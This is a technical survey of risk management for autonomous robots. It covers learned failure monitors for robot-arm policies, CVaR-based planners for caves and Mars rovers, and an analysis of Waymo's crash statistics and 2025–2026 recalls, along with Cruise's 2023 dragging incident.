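A useless monitor scores 0.5, so these losses are larger than they look. ReAP lost about 12% of its margin above 0.5 when it moved from OpenVLA to π0, and about 36% when it moved from π0 to OpenVLA. On three tasks it had not been trained on, it scored only 0.568, even though Liu and colleagues had reset the thresholds using successful runs of those tasks. These tests changed the policy or the task, but not the cameras or lighting.

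Liu and colleagues also tested FIPER and compared its alarms with the moment when each failure began, as estimated by another AI model. On average, FIPER's alarms came late by 18% of the run's length for π0 and 49% for OpenVLA, while ReAP's came early by 5% and 8%. The OpenVLA comparison puts FIPER at a disadvantage because that policy normally outputs one fixed action at a time, and the researchers had to add artificial variation to calculate the uncertainty score. FIPER's balanced accuracy for OpenVLA was still higher than ReAP's, at 0.81 against 0.77, which shows that this measure depends little on timing.

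### Learning from each outcome

All these monitors stay fixed once the robot starts work. Jadhav and colleagues instead let theirs learn from the result of every run. A neural network, trained beforehand, turns the policy's internal activity into a list of 130 numbers, z. The risk score is a weighted sum of these numbers. After each run, the monitor recalculates only the weights θ. Apart from a few refinements, it chooses those that minimise

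Σ (y − θ·z)² + a‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here y is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded, and θ₀ is the original weights. The first term fits the weights to the outcomes so far. The second keeps them close to θ₀ while there are few outcomes, and the constant a sets how strongly.

Adaptive conformal inference also adjusts the threshold. With a target false-alarm rate of 10%, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and each successful run without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. These changes cancel out when exactly one successful run in ten sets off an alarm. After N successful runs, the overall false-alarm rate must be within 21/N of the target, whatever has changed. That is about two percentage points after 1,000 successful runs, but 21 points after 100, which is too wide to be much use.

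The threshold has to be adjusted only after successful runs, because an alarm during a failed run is correct. When Jadhav and colleagues also adjusted it after failures, it rose so far that the monitor caught only 29% of failures, compared with 94% when they adjusted it only after successes. The guarantee covers the average false alarm rate over the whole period, not the rate in each condition. When lighting and objects changed together, the rate rose to between 19% and 37%.

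In simulation, every failed run lasts until the time limit, so a clock alone could identify all the failures in one set of tasks with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. To compare monitors fairly, Jadhav and colleagues used scores only up to the length of the shortest run of each task, which reduced the clock's AUROC to 0.5.

On this measure, learning improved the ranking in four of five simulated test sets, by 0.02 to 0.05. It made no clear difference in the fifth, which used a policy the researchers had trained themselves. They also replayed 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on real arms, in which the task or the policy version changed without notice. After the change, the AUROC was 0.54 for the fixed monitor and 0.66 for the learning monitor. The two did not differ in the first ten runs, but by runs 21 to 30 the fixed monitor's AUROC was 0.51 and the learning monitor's was 0.71. Before any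 change, the learning monitor was worse, at 0.56 against 0.62, because a handful of outcomes added more noise than information.

### Visible outcomes and affordable failures

This kind of learning requires a report of whether each run succeeded. Success is easy to judge when a block must end up in a box, but harder when a tightened screw may work loose a month later. On the recorded real runs, hiding half of the outcomes lowered the AUROC by 0.06, and reversing a fifth of them lowered it by about 0.04.

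The learning monitor also needs failures to learn from. In simulation, Jadhav and colleagues chose changes that made the policy fail in roughly 40% of runs. At that rate, the 20 runs before the learning monitor had a clear lead would include about eight failures. That is acceptable for a robot handling parcels in a warehouse, but not for one lifting hospital patients.

When an alarm stops the robot, no one can observe whether it would have failed. The same problem arises when a car brakes on a warning. Jadhav and colleagues tested the effect in simulation by stopping about half of the runs that set off an alarm and letting the others continue. The AUROC changed by at most 0.02. Doing the same on a real robot would mean deliberately continuing half of the runs in which the monitor had predicted a failure.

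## Robots crossing unmapped ground

A robot exploring a cave or driving on Mars crosses ground that nobody has mapped in detail. Dynamic risk management can still work there because rocks mostly stay where they are, gravity and friction follow known laws, and the robot can usually stop and look again. Risk estimates tend to fail where one of these advantages is missing, such as on soft sand or among moving people.

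### The average of the worst outcomes

A planner that compares routes by their average cost may pick one that is usually easy but occasionally disastrous. Suppose a robot can cross a pile of rubble or go around it, and each route has ten equally likely outcomes.

| Route | Cost of each outcome | Average | Average of the worst two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the rubble | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 20 | 3 | 11 |
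| Around it | 4 every time | 4 | 4 |

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst share of outcomes, here the worst 20%. The rubble has the lower average loss, but the detour has the lower CVaR. Choosing a smaller share makes the measure more cautious. At 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average, and at a very small share it reflects only the worst case.

CVaR also reflects how bad the worst outcomes are. If the worst crossing had a cost of 200 instead of 20, the CVaR would rise from 11 to 101, while the second-worst cost would still be 2. Some papers label a CVaR by the share of outcomes it averages and others by the share it leaves out. The figures below use the share it averages.

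### From laser scans to a cost

*STEP* (Fan, Otsu and colleagues, 2021) presents a planner built around this measure for robots in caves, tunnels and ruins. The robot merges its recent laser scans into a grid of ground heights. For each cell, the software rates several hazards, including collisions, steps, tipping over and slipping. Each rating has an average μ and a standard deviation σ, and σ grows when the robot's position is uncertain or the cell has few measurements.

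The software adds the ratings with fixed weights and treats the total as normally distributed. The CVaR is then

cost = μ + kσ

where k depends only on the level of caution. It is about 0.2 for the worst 90% of outcomes, 0.8 for the worst half and 1.75 for the worst 10%. The next table uses invented numbers.

| Patch of ground | μ | σ | Cost, worst 90% | Cost, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough but clearly visible | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
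| Smoother but half hidden | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| The half-hidden patch seen up close | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

A bold robot would cross the half-hidden patch at once. A cautious one would avoid it until a closer look reduced the uncertainty.

The planner searches the grid for a long-range route with a low total cost, then works out movements that the robot can physically carry out over the next stretch. It forbids cells above a maximum risk and limits the robot's tilt. If every candidate movement leads to a collision, the robot brakes as hard as it can, though Fan and colleagues acknowledge that it may still hit something.

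In their field trials, a wheeled Husky robot explored two levels of an abandoned subway, an area of about 200 by 100 metres. A four-legged Spot robot covered 420 metres of a Californian lava tube in 24 minutes and reached every goal it received. An earlier planner that ignored uncertainty often switched back and forth between routes as sensor noise made obstacles appear and disappear.

The trials show that the method can work in places the robot has never seen, but they do not compare the estimated costs with how often the robot falls or collides with something. The cost is not a probability, and the size of its tail comes from an assumed normal curve, not from accident records. Fan and colleagues also treat the hazards as independent, so if a steep cell is also likely to be slippery, the calculated spread is too small.

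In *Dynamic Lambda-Field*, Laconte, Randriamiarintsoa and colleagues (2021) object that a weighted sum of collision, slippage and other hazards has no physical meaning, so they measure risk as the largest change in kinetic energy that a collision would cause. They also replace each cell's collision probability with a rate per square metre, because the collision probability computed for a path on an ordinary grid depends on the cell size. For example, a path through ten cells with a 10% chance of collision each has a 65% chance of collision overall. If the cells are half as long and each keeps the 10%, the same path crosses twenty cells and the total rises to 88%.

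*EGT* (2026) predicts whether a particular robot and its controller can follow a given path. Slipping and tipping count as failures when they make the robot stray from the path or stop making progress. Because the estimate refers to a definite event, engineers can check it against actual drives.

### A learned proposal and a geometric check

A Mars rover must avoid serious mistakes while planning with little computing power. The planner on NASA's Perseverance rover, called ENav, builds a height map from stereo images and evaluates 1,694 paths, each about six metres long. A geometric program called ACE checks the rover's clearance every 25 centimetres, so a full path takes 24 checks. ENav sorts the paths by estimated travel time and roughness and checks them from the top of the list. When rocks block the quickest paths, ENav uses many checks on paths the rover cannot take.

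*MLNav* (Daftry, Abcouwer and colleagues, 2022) added a neural network, trained on 9,500 examples from artificial terrain, that predicts from the height map where ACE would find a collision. The planner uses these predictions to put the most promising paths first, but ACE must still approve a path before the rover drives it, so a bad prediction wastes time without letting an unchecked path through. This protection depends on how accurate ACE's height map is and how well the rover follows the approved path.

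They compared the two planners in simulation. These are the results for steep or rocky terrain.

| Measure | ENav | MLNav |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 69.9% | 72.5% |
| Clearance checks per planning cycle | 377 | 283 |
| Planning cycles that needed extra checks | 20% | 7.1% |

The difference in success rate between the two planners is within experimental error. No run with either planner broke a safety limit, and runs failed only because the planner timed out or found no path. In a variant that stopped checking at the first safe path, extending the plan from six metres to nine cut MLNav's success rate from 69.3% to 59.9%. Daftry and colleagues suspect wheel slip and errors in the stereo images, which may be much worse at that distance.

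The researchers also ran both planners in simulation on the terrain of two real Perseverance drives, reconstructed from the rover's images. MLNav reduced the number of checks from 284 to 43 on one drive and from 271 to 28 on the other, although its network had not been trained on Martian terrain. Part of this reduction probably came from letting MLNav stop at the first safe path, whereas ENav normally makes about 275 checks even if it finds one sooner. On easy artificial terrain, removing this minimum cut ENav's checks from 275 to 74, and adding the network cut them to 39.

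ENav had driven the rover on both occasions, while MLNav ran only in simulation. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) dates the first AI-planned drives on Mars to 8 and 10 December 2025. Engineers plotted the route for these drives with a different system, Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude, according to the company's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. Electronic Specifier's *NASA’s Rover completes AI-planned drive on Mars* adds that the model worked from orbital images and slope data, and that engineers ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover before sending them. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

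These drives also used a physical check separate from the learned proposal, but the check took place on Earth. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth could have stopped the rover in time. Two successful drives give little evidence of how often such plans would fail.

### Caution that changes on the way

STEP can change its risk tolerance during a mission. If the robot is trapped and the planner finds no acceptable route, the software gradually accepts more risk until it finds one. *TravSUITE* (2026) applies a similar rule to an off-road vehicle, lowering the risk tolerance at high speed and raising it when the vehicle is barely moving.

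A learned agent can also adjust its own caution. It learns a distribution of future rewards for each action and can then compare actions by their average reward over the worst share of outcomes. In *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021) set this share by how unfamiliar the current state was. They measured unfamiliarity with a pair of neural networks, as FIPER later did for robot arms. The share is e⁻ᵘ, where u is the unfamiliarity relative to its running average. The agent averages all outcomes in a fully familiar state, the worst 37% at u = 1, and the worst 14% at u = 2.

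Schubert and colleagues argue that no fixed level of caution suits every environment. They computed a policy for a gridworld with lava and a light south wind, then tested it in other winds at about ten levels of caution. The best level differed from one wind to the next, and in a light east wind the failure rate ranged from 34% to 49% depending on the level. This is weak evidence because each level had only 100 test episodes. With that few, ten equally risky policies would typically show a gap of about 15 percentage points between the highest and lowest failure rates by chance.

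The results for a simulated two-legged robot on obstacle courses are stronger. By the end of training, the adaptive agent fell about a quarter as often as one that weighed all outcomes equally, and as little as one-seventh as often as agents with fixed caution. Some of the fixed-caution agents earned slightly more reward. On another task, caution slowed learning in some runs because the robot explored too little. The method assumes that unfamiliar states are dangerous. This is plausible for an agent that has learned to avoid falls, but it was not always true for the robot arms.

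Feng, Rubio-Solis and colleagues (2026), in *DUGM-R*, instead trained a network to estimate collision risk directly. Their small wheeled robot drives among people and furniture indoors. They trained its ordinary policy and froze it, then recorded 50,000 simulated episodes. The network learned from these episodes to score the risk of a collision within four seconds if the robot kept following that policy. A separate recovery policy takes over when the score exceeds 0.634 and hands back control once the score falls to 0.317.

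Training gave extra weight to the rare collisions and nobody calibrated the output afterwards, so a score of 0.634 does not mean a 63% chance of collision. Feng and colleagues chose the threshold based on how well it worked as an alarm. On validation data, it caught 90% of the dangerous moments and flagged 1.14% of the harmless ones.

| Test | Runs per version | Collisions without recovery | Collisions with recovery | Timeouts without recovery | Timeouts with recovery |
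|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated clinic | 90 | 25.6% | 13.3% | 5.6% | 10.0% |
| Real corridors, offices and reception areas | 24 | 20.8% | 4.2% | 0% | 12.5% |

The risk score was still useful in the clinic and the real rooms, neither of which had appeared in training. However, the test in real rooms was small, with five collisions without recovery and one with it. If recovery had no effect, a difference at least that large in its favour would occur about 9% of the time. A conventional planner had an even lower collision rate in the simulated clinic, at 3.3%, but it ran out of time in 61.1% of runs.

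Both methods need a signal of danger, such as unfamiliarity or a collision score. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, wanted a method that doesn't need one, because a boat's sensors may not reveal a current until it pushes the boat off course. Their agent treats the right level of caution as unknown. For each action, it considers many weightings of the possible outcomes, all fairly close to equal, and keeps the lowest score that any of them gives. It then takes the action whose lowest score is highest.

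They tested this on a simulated boat among obstacles and hidden whirlpools. The table shows collision rates for the same trained agent under three rules for choosing actions. Leaving the test area counts as a collision.

| Difficulty | Worst quarter of outcomes only | All outcomes equally | Pessimistic weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.0% | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Medium | 89.3% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
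| Hard | 90.7% | 18.0% | 13.3% |

Extreme caution was by far the most dangerous setting. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to lost information, since the boat ignores three quarters of the predicted outcomes when choosing an action. In the easy environment, its few successful trips also took about four times as long, which would be consistent with the boat hesitating while the current carried it away.

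Much of the improvement came from training the agent with many different weightings of outcomes. In the hard setting, an existing method that weighed all outcomes equally succeeded in 73.3% of runs. The new training raised this to 82.7%, and the pessimistic rule raised it to 86.7%. For a simulated indoor drone, the method increased successes from about 70% to 84% but did not reduce collisions, which stayed at 6% to 7%. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a physical robot.

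### When another look does not help

A laser scanner measures the shape of the ground but not whether a smooth crust will support a wheel. If soft sand looks like firm ground, a second scan makes the height map more precise but does not correct the risk estimate. In STEP's formula, σ shrinks while μ remains too low, so the estimate becomes more certain as the robot approaches the sand. STEP also accounts for the surface material, but this helps only if grip can be judged from the surface's appearance.

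*DRIVE Through the Unpredictability* (2025) measured such hidden properties by driving two robots, weighing 75 and 470 kilograms, for nearly 15 kilometres on asphalt, grass, gravel, mud, sand and ice. The measurements show how far a robot's movement departs from its commands. But a robot can collect them only by driving on that ground, which already exposes it to the danger. Rules that make a slow or trapped robot less cautious are risky here, because slow progress may be the first sign that its wheels are digging in.

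Stopping can also fail on a slope. A robot with locked wheels stays put only if the tangent of the slope angle is no greater than the friction coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.3, the limit is about 17 degrees. On a 20-degree slope, the robot would accelerate downhill at about 0.6 metres per second squared and slide nearly three metres in the first three seconds. The planner therefore has to assess the slope before the robot drives onto it.

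*STEP* (Dixit, Fan and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up based on an underground robotics competition, added recovery manoeuvres for robots already in trouble, for example tilted on rubble or touching a wall. In such a position, the normal safety margins may rule out every movement, so the robot has to plan its escape with smaller margins.

A robot loses the advantage of still surroundings when people are moving around it. Feng and colleagues' robot uses a map that projects each person forward at no more than 0.7 metres per second, about half of normal walking speed. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second could be 2.8 metres beyond the predicted position after four seconds. The robot can move less than a metre in that time, so it may be unable to get out of the way, and a person can still walk into it if it stops. A collision with a small indoor robot usually has minor consequences, but one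 with a car is far more serious, and a car may also have nowhere safe to stop.

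## Robotaxis on public roads

Robotaxis carry paying passengers without a driver, on streets where people move quickly and a stopped car can be a hazard. The largest operator in the United States is Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its cars have driven far enough for a statistical comparison with human drivers, in which they do very well. But between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed five recalls after its cars drove past stopped school buses, into flood water and through roadworks.

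### Crashes compared with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its website, Waymo compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo gives.

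| Outcome | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |

Three serious crashes are few enough for chance to matter. A true average between about 0.6 and 8.8 crashes could plausibly produce three, so the real reduction may be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Waymo does not yet compare fatal crashes separately because it has driven too few miles.

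The advantage also varies with the type of crash. These are the six types that cause the most injury crashes among human drivers.

| Crash with a reported injury | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 15 | 404 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 88 | 169 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 | −97% |
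| Vehicles colliding sideways | 12 | 68 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | −86% |

Rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected for human drivers. A car can do little to avoid being hit from behind, which may explain part of the difference. Robotaxis braking unexpectedly could also contribute, and the totals do not show which vehicle hit the other.

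One of the pedestrian collisions happened near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, when a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked car. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) quotes a Waymo statement that the robotaxi braked from 17 miles per hour to less than six before it hit the child. At six miles per hour, a car has about an eighth of the kinetic energy it has at 17. Two federal agencies are investigating the collision.

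### How sound is the benchmark?

Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. They count only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because crash rates vary greatly from place to place. For crashes with any injury, the human rate is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rates in the two cities are much closer, at 0.67 and 0.56.

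The benchmark counts vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. Waymo's rate also counts vehicles, so comparing it with a rate that counts each crash once would make Waymo's cars look about twice as dangerous as they are.

Police don't learn of some crashes involving human drivers, whereas Waymo must report even minor contact to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. The researchers therefore assume that police records miss 32% of human drivers' injury crashes. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower. They don't correct the human figures for airbag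 deployments or serious injuries, so those comparisons may understate Waymo's advantage.

Waymo did this work itself, but others can check it because the crash reports are public. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study from 2025, covered the first 56.7 million miles. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as it put more cars on the road. The journalist Hawkins reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's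 data incomplete.

Waymo concedes several gaps. Crashes are more common late at night, but the mileage data do not allow an adjustment for time of day. None of the five areas gets much snow. The human average also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, so a robotaxi can beat it without being safer than a sober driver in a new car. Waymo cites a study of 25 million miles, carried out with the insurer Swiss Re, that accounts for the age of the cars. In that study, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference. No comparable figure exists for sober drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

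Two limitations of the comparison matter more for risk assessment during operation: it leaves out freeways, and it pools data from every software version since driverless service began. If a new release makes the cars more dangerous in one kind of situation, data from years of earlier driving dilute the effect.

### Passing stopped school buses

A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles has to file a recall with NHTSA. A robotaxi recall is often a software update, and the cars can stay in service. The table lists the five recalls. The two in November 2026 appear to cover Waymo's whole driverless fleet.

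| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Incidents described | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped or slowed for a school bus, then passed it | 12 police citations | New software |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for flood water but did not stop | 1 | Narrower operating conditions |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into freeway work zones | 13 | New software |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Drove in closed freeway lanes | 11 | No freeway driving |
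| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off after losing sight of a police officer | 1 collision | New software |

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars slowed down or stopped, but some then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, traces this to two parts of the software. One part moved the car out of the way when it was obstructing a priority vehicle, such as a bus, and had worked without this problem for some time. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed the other part, which predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated the car as obstructing the bus it had stopped for.

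The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on 22 September. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. The company said that no collisions had occurred and that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That protects children less than stopping does, because a child can step out from a place the sensors cannot see. Austin's school district documented 19 violations. In one, NPR reports, a car passed the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

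A year later, NHTSA began an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo said the new software was in every car. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

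Neither statement settles the question. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the correction was complete, and the inquiry opened almost twelve months after that. So even if violations had become six times rarer, about half of them would still have come after the correction. Calculating the actual change would require the number of incidents and the number of times the cars met a stopped bus. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents. The absence of citations is also weak evidence, because a car can break the rule without receiving one. Still, the violations continued after a correction that was supposed to end them.

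### Driving into flood water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and drove in instead of stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on higher-speed roads.

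The car's perception system had therefore given a useful warning, but the car took the wrong action. Slowing down is a reasonable response to most hazards because it shortens the stopping distance and makes a collision less severe. It helps much less in deep water, where a car can lose control even at low speed.

On the same day, Waymo narrowed its operational design domain, the conditions in which its cars may drive. While it worked on a permanent remedy, it used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. Such a restriction depends on predicting where flooding will occur. In May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. This suggests that the narrower domain still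 included some places where the cars could encounter deep water.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo made the most attempts to correct its cars' behaviour in freeway work zones, and the problem returned after each one. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six incidents in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which cars drove past signs for a closed ramp and into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to recognise closures.

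On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the work zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The second cause would be an error in how the planner weighed risks against each other. One passenger told CBS News that in May his car sped up among construction signs and lights while police pursued it, and that he and his fiancée expected to die.

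Waymo stopped freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles to update their software. The update recognised work zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, four days before the last vehicle received the update.

The third series came in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from the documents for recall 26E086 that cars had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to overtake California Highway Patrol officers during a traffic break and briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that in a traffic break, a patrol car with flashing lights weaves slowly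 across all the lanes to hold vehicles back, often so that people can clear debris or an accident ahead. Hogan had never heard of the practice when he first encountered it, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active work zones, where they could hit workers. A spokesperson told KQED that the latest incidents had come after earlier restrictions and corrections (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, 2026). The ban will last until Waymo shows it has solved the problem.

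Waymo said the work-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and it suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. It then filed the recall, but had no permanent remedy at the end of November. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* quotes a spokesperson who called such recalls standard steps in refining the technology as it moves into more complex environments. That fairly describes how the company learns, but road workers standing a few metres from the cars are among those at risk in the meantime.

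### An officer out of sight

The other recall in November followed a collision on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), the robotaxi stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's view. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

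The instruction to stop still applied, although nothing in the latest images showed it. As with Geibel and Wysotzki's simulated tank, the correct risk estimate depends on earlier events. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

Hogan expects many more problems of this kind because driving is partly a social activity. People wave each other through junctions, look at faces to guess intentions, and improvise who goes first when the lights fail. A person directing traffic may not be a police officer, or a diversion may lead a robotaxi onto a road it is not allowed to use. Engineers can add each of these cases to their list once they have thought of it or a car has encountered it.

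### Why the average stays low

A fleet can have very few crashes and still repeatedly mishandle unlisted situations, because these situations are rare and an average crash rate weights each situation by how often it occurs. If Waymo's cars met an unfamiliar arrangement of cones once every million miles, and 5% of those encounters ended in an injury crash, its rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.72 injury crashes per million miles. Its advantage over human drivers would fall from 82% to 81%. Each encounter would be as dangerous as about 75,000 miles of ordinary Waymo driving, but the change in the total would be too small to detect.

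The real incidents were probably about that rare. Waymo's cars drove two million miles a week in 2025. Even at that pace, the eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November 2026 would come to about one per million miles, and the fleet has grown since. The rate per freeway mile must be higher, because only part of the driving was on freeways.

The crash comparison would also miss most of the incidents, however common they were, because a car that passes a school bus or drives through a work zone without hitting anything has not crashed. It also excludes freeways, where two of the five recalls arose. The crash statistics are good evidence that Waymo's cars cause less harm than human drivers on the streets where they have driven so far, but they give little information about the risk at a particular moment, such as when a car encounters a patrol car or a flooded underpass.

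Incidents without harm also accumulate faster than serious crashes, so they give better early warning, provided that someone records them. The fleet had three serious crashes in 271 million miles, whereas a dozen citations in under two months were enough to reveal a fault in the August software.

### One fault in every car

Human drivers make their mistakes separately, but robotaxis in a fleet run the same software and can fail together. Suppose 1,000 cars each have a 1% chance of getting stuck in a given hour, so that ten get stuck on average. If the causes are independent, the number will almost never exceed 25, and the effect on the city will be small. If the cause is instead a single trigger that affects all the cars at once, such as a faulty update, the average is still ten, but all 1,000 cars get stuck in one hour out of 100 and none do in the other 99.

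Waymo's incidents tended to come in groups. Five cars entered roadworks in Phoenix on one day, seven entered roadworks in the Bay Area on another, and three more entered closed lanes on 9 November. Each group may reflect one badly marked closure that many cars passed, so five entries do not count as five independent pieces of evidence about how often the software fails. Waymo could have protected the other cars if it had detected the first car's mistake and closed the road to its fleet in time.

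Shared software also makes faults much faster to correct. Waymo replaced the school bus software in more than 3,000 cars within twelve days, and no authority could retrain 3,000 human drivers that quickly. An update can also spread new faults just as quickly, as the August release showed.

### Pulling over after a collision

A robotaxi's usual fallback is to stop where it is or pull over. In two well-known cases in San Francisco, this fallback caused harm or spread disruption.

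On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her too, and stopped. It then moved off again to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

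In January 2024, Cruise published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the software had mistaken the frontal impact for a side collision. The software was programmed to clear the lane after a side collision, so the car pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. One of the car's cameras had the pedestrian's lower legs in view throughout, but the software did not classify or track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

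Pulling over is often sensible after a minor collision, but the choice depends on how likely it is that someone is under the car. Suppose that blocking the lane has an expected harm of 2 and dragging a person has a harm of 1,000. Pulling over is then better only if the probability of a person underneath is below 0.2%. Such a low estimate is not justified when the car has just hit something and its software has lost track of a pedestrian who was in front of it a moment earlier. The Cruise car instead classified the impact and carried out the response assigned to that category, without accounting for how uncertain the classification was.

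Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay still after similar collisions. It estimated that, without the change, a collision of this type with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that had driven Waymo's 271 million miles would have had about 3 to 27 such collisions. A fleet that had driven fewer miles might have had none, so the risk would not have shown up in its record.

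The collision also showed how much outside supervision depends on what a company discloses. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's staff relied on a video to inform regulators and did not point out the dragging, even though poor internet connections disrupted the video in some meetings. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the collision.

### Stopping to ask for help

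On 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to almost a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* states that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But many other Waymo cars stopped at intersections and stayed there with their hazard lights flashing.

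When a Waymo car's software is uncertain how to proceed, it can send a request for advice to a remote worker. The worker, who does not steer the car, can indicate the safest action, and the car then usually continues. Waymo had introduced extra confirmation requests at dark traffic signals as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked well in smaller power failures. This time, a large part of the fleet sent requests at once. The remote staff fell behind, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

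A queue with invented numbers shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day five arrive each minute, and no car waits long. In a blackout 30 arrive each minute, so the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes. If only 19 requests arrived each minute, no lasting queue would form. A rule that is safe when one car has a problem can therefore bring traffic to a halt when the whole fleet follows it. Cars waiting for help also block others, which may then need help too.

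Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Mayor Daniel Lurie heard that some were blocking emergency vehicles and phoned the company's chief executive to have them removed. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the following afternoon. The crash comparison would not include harm from a delayed ambulance, although it does include crashes in which a driver hits a stopped robotaxi.

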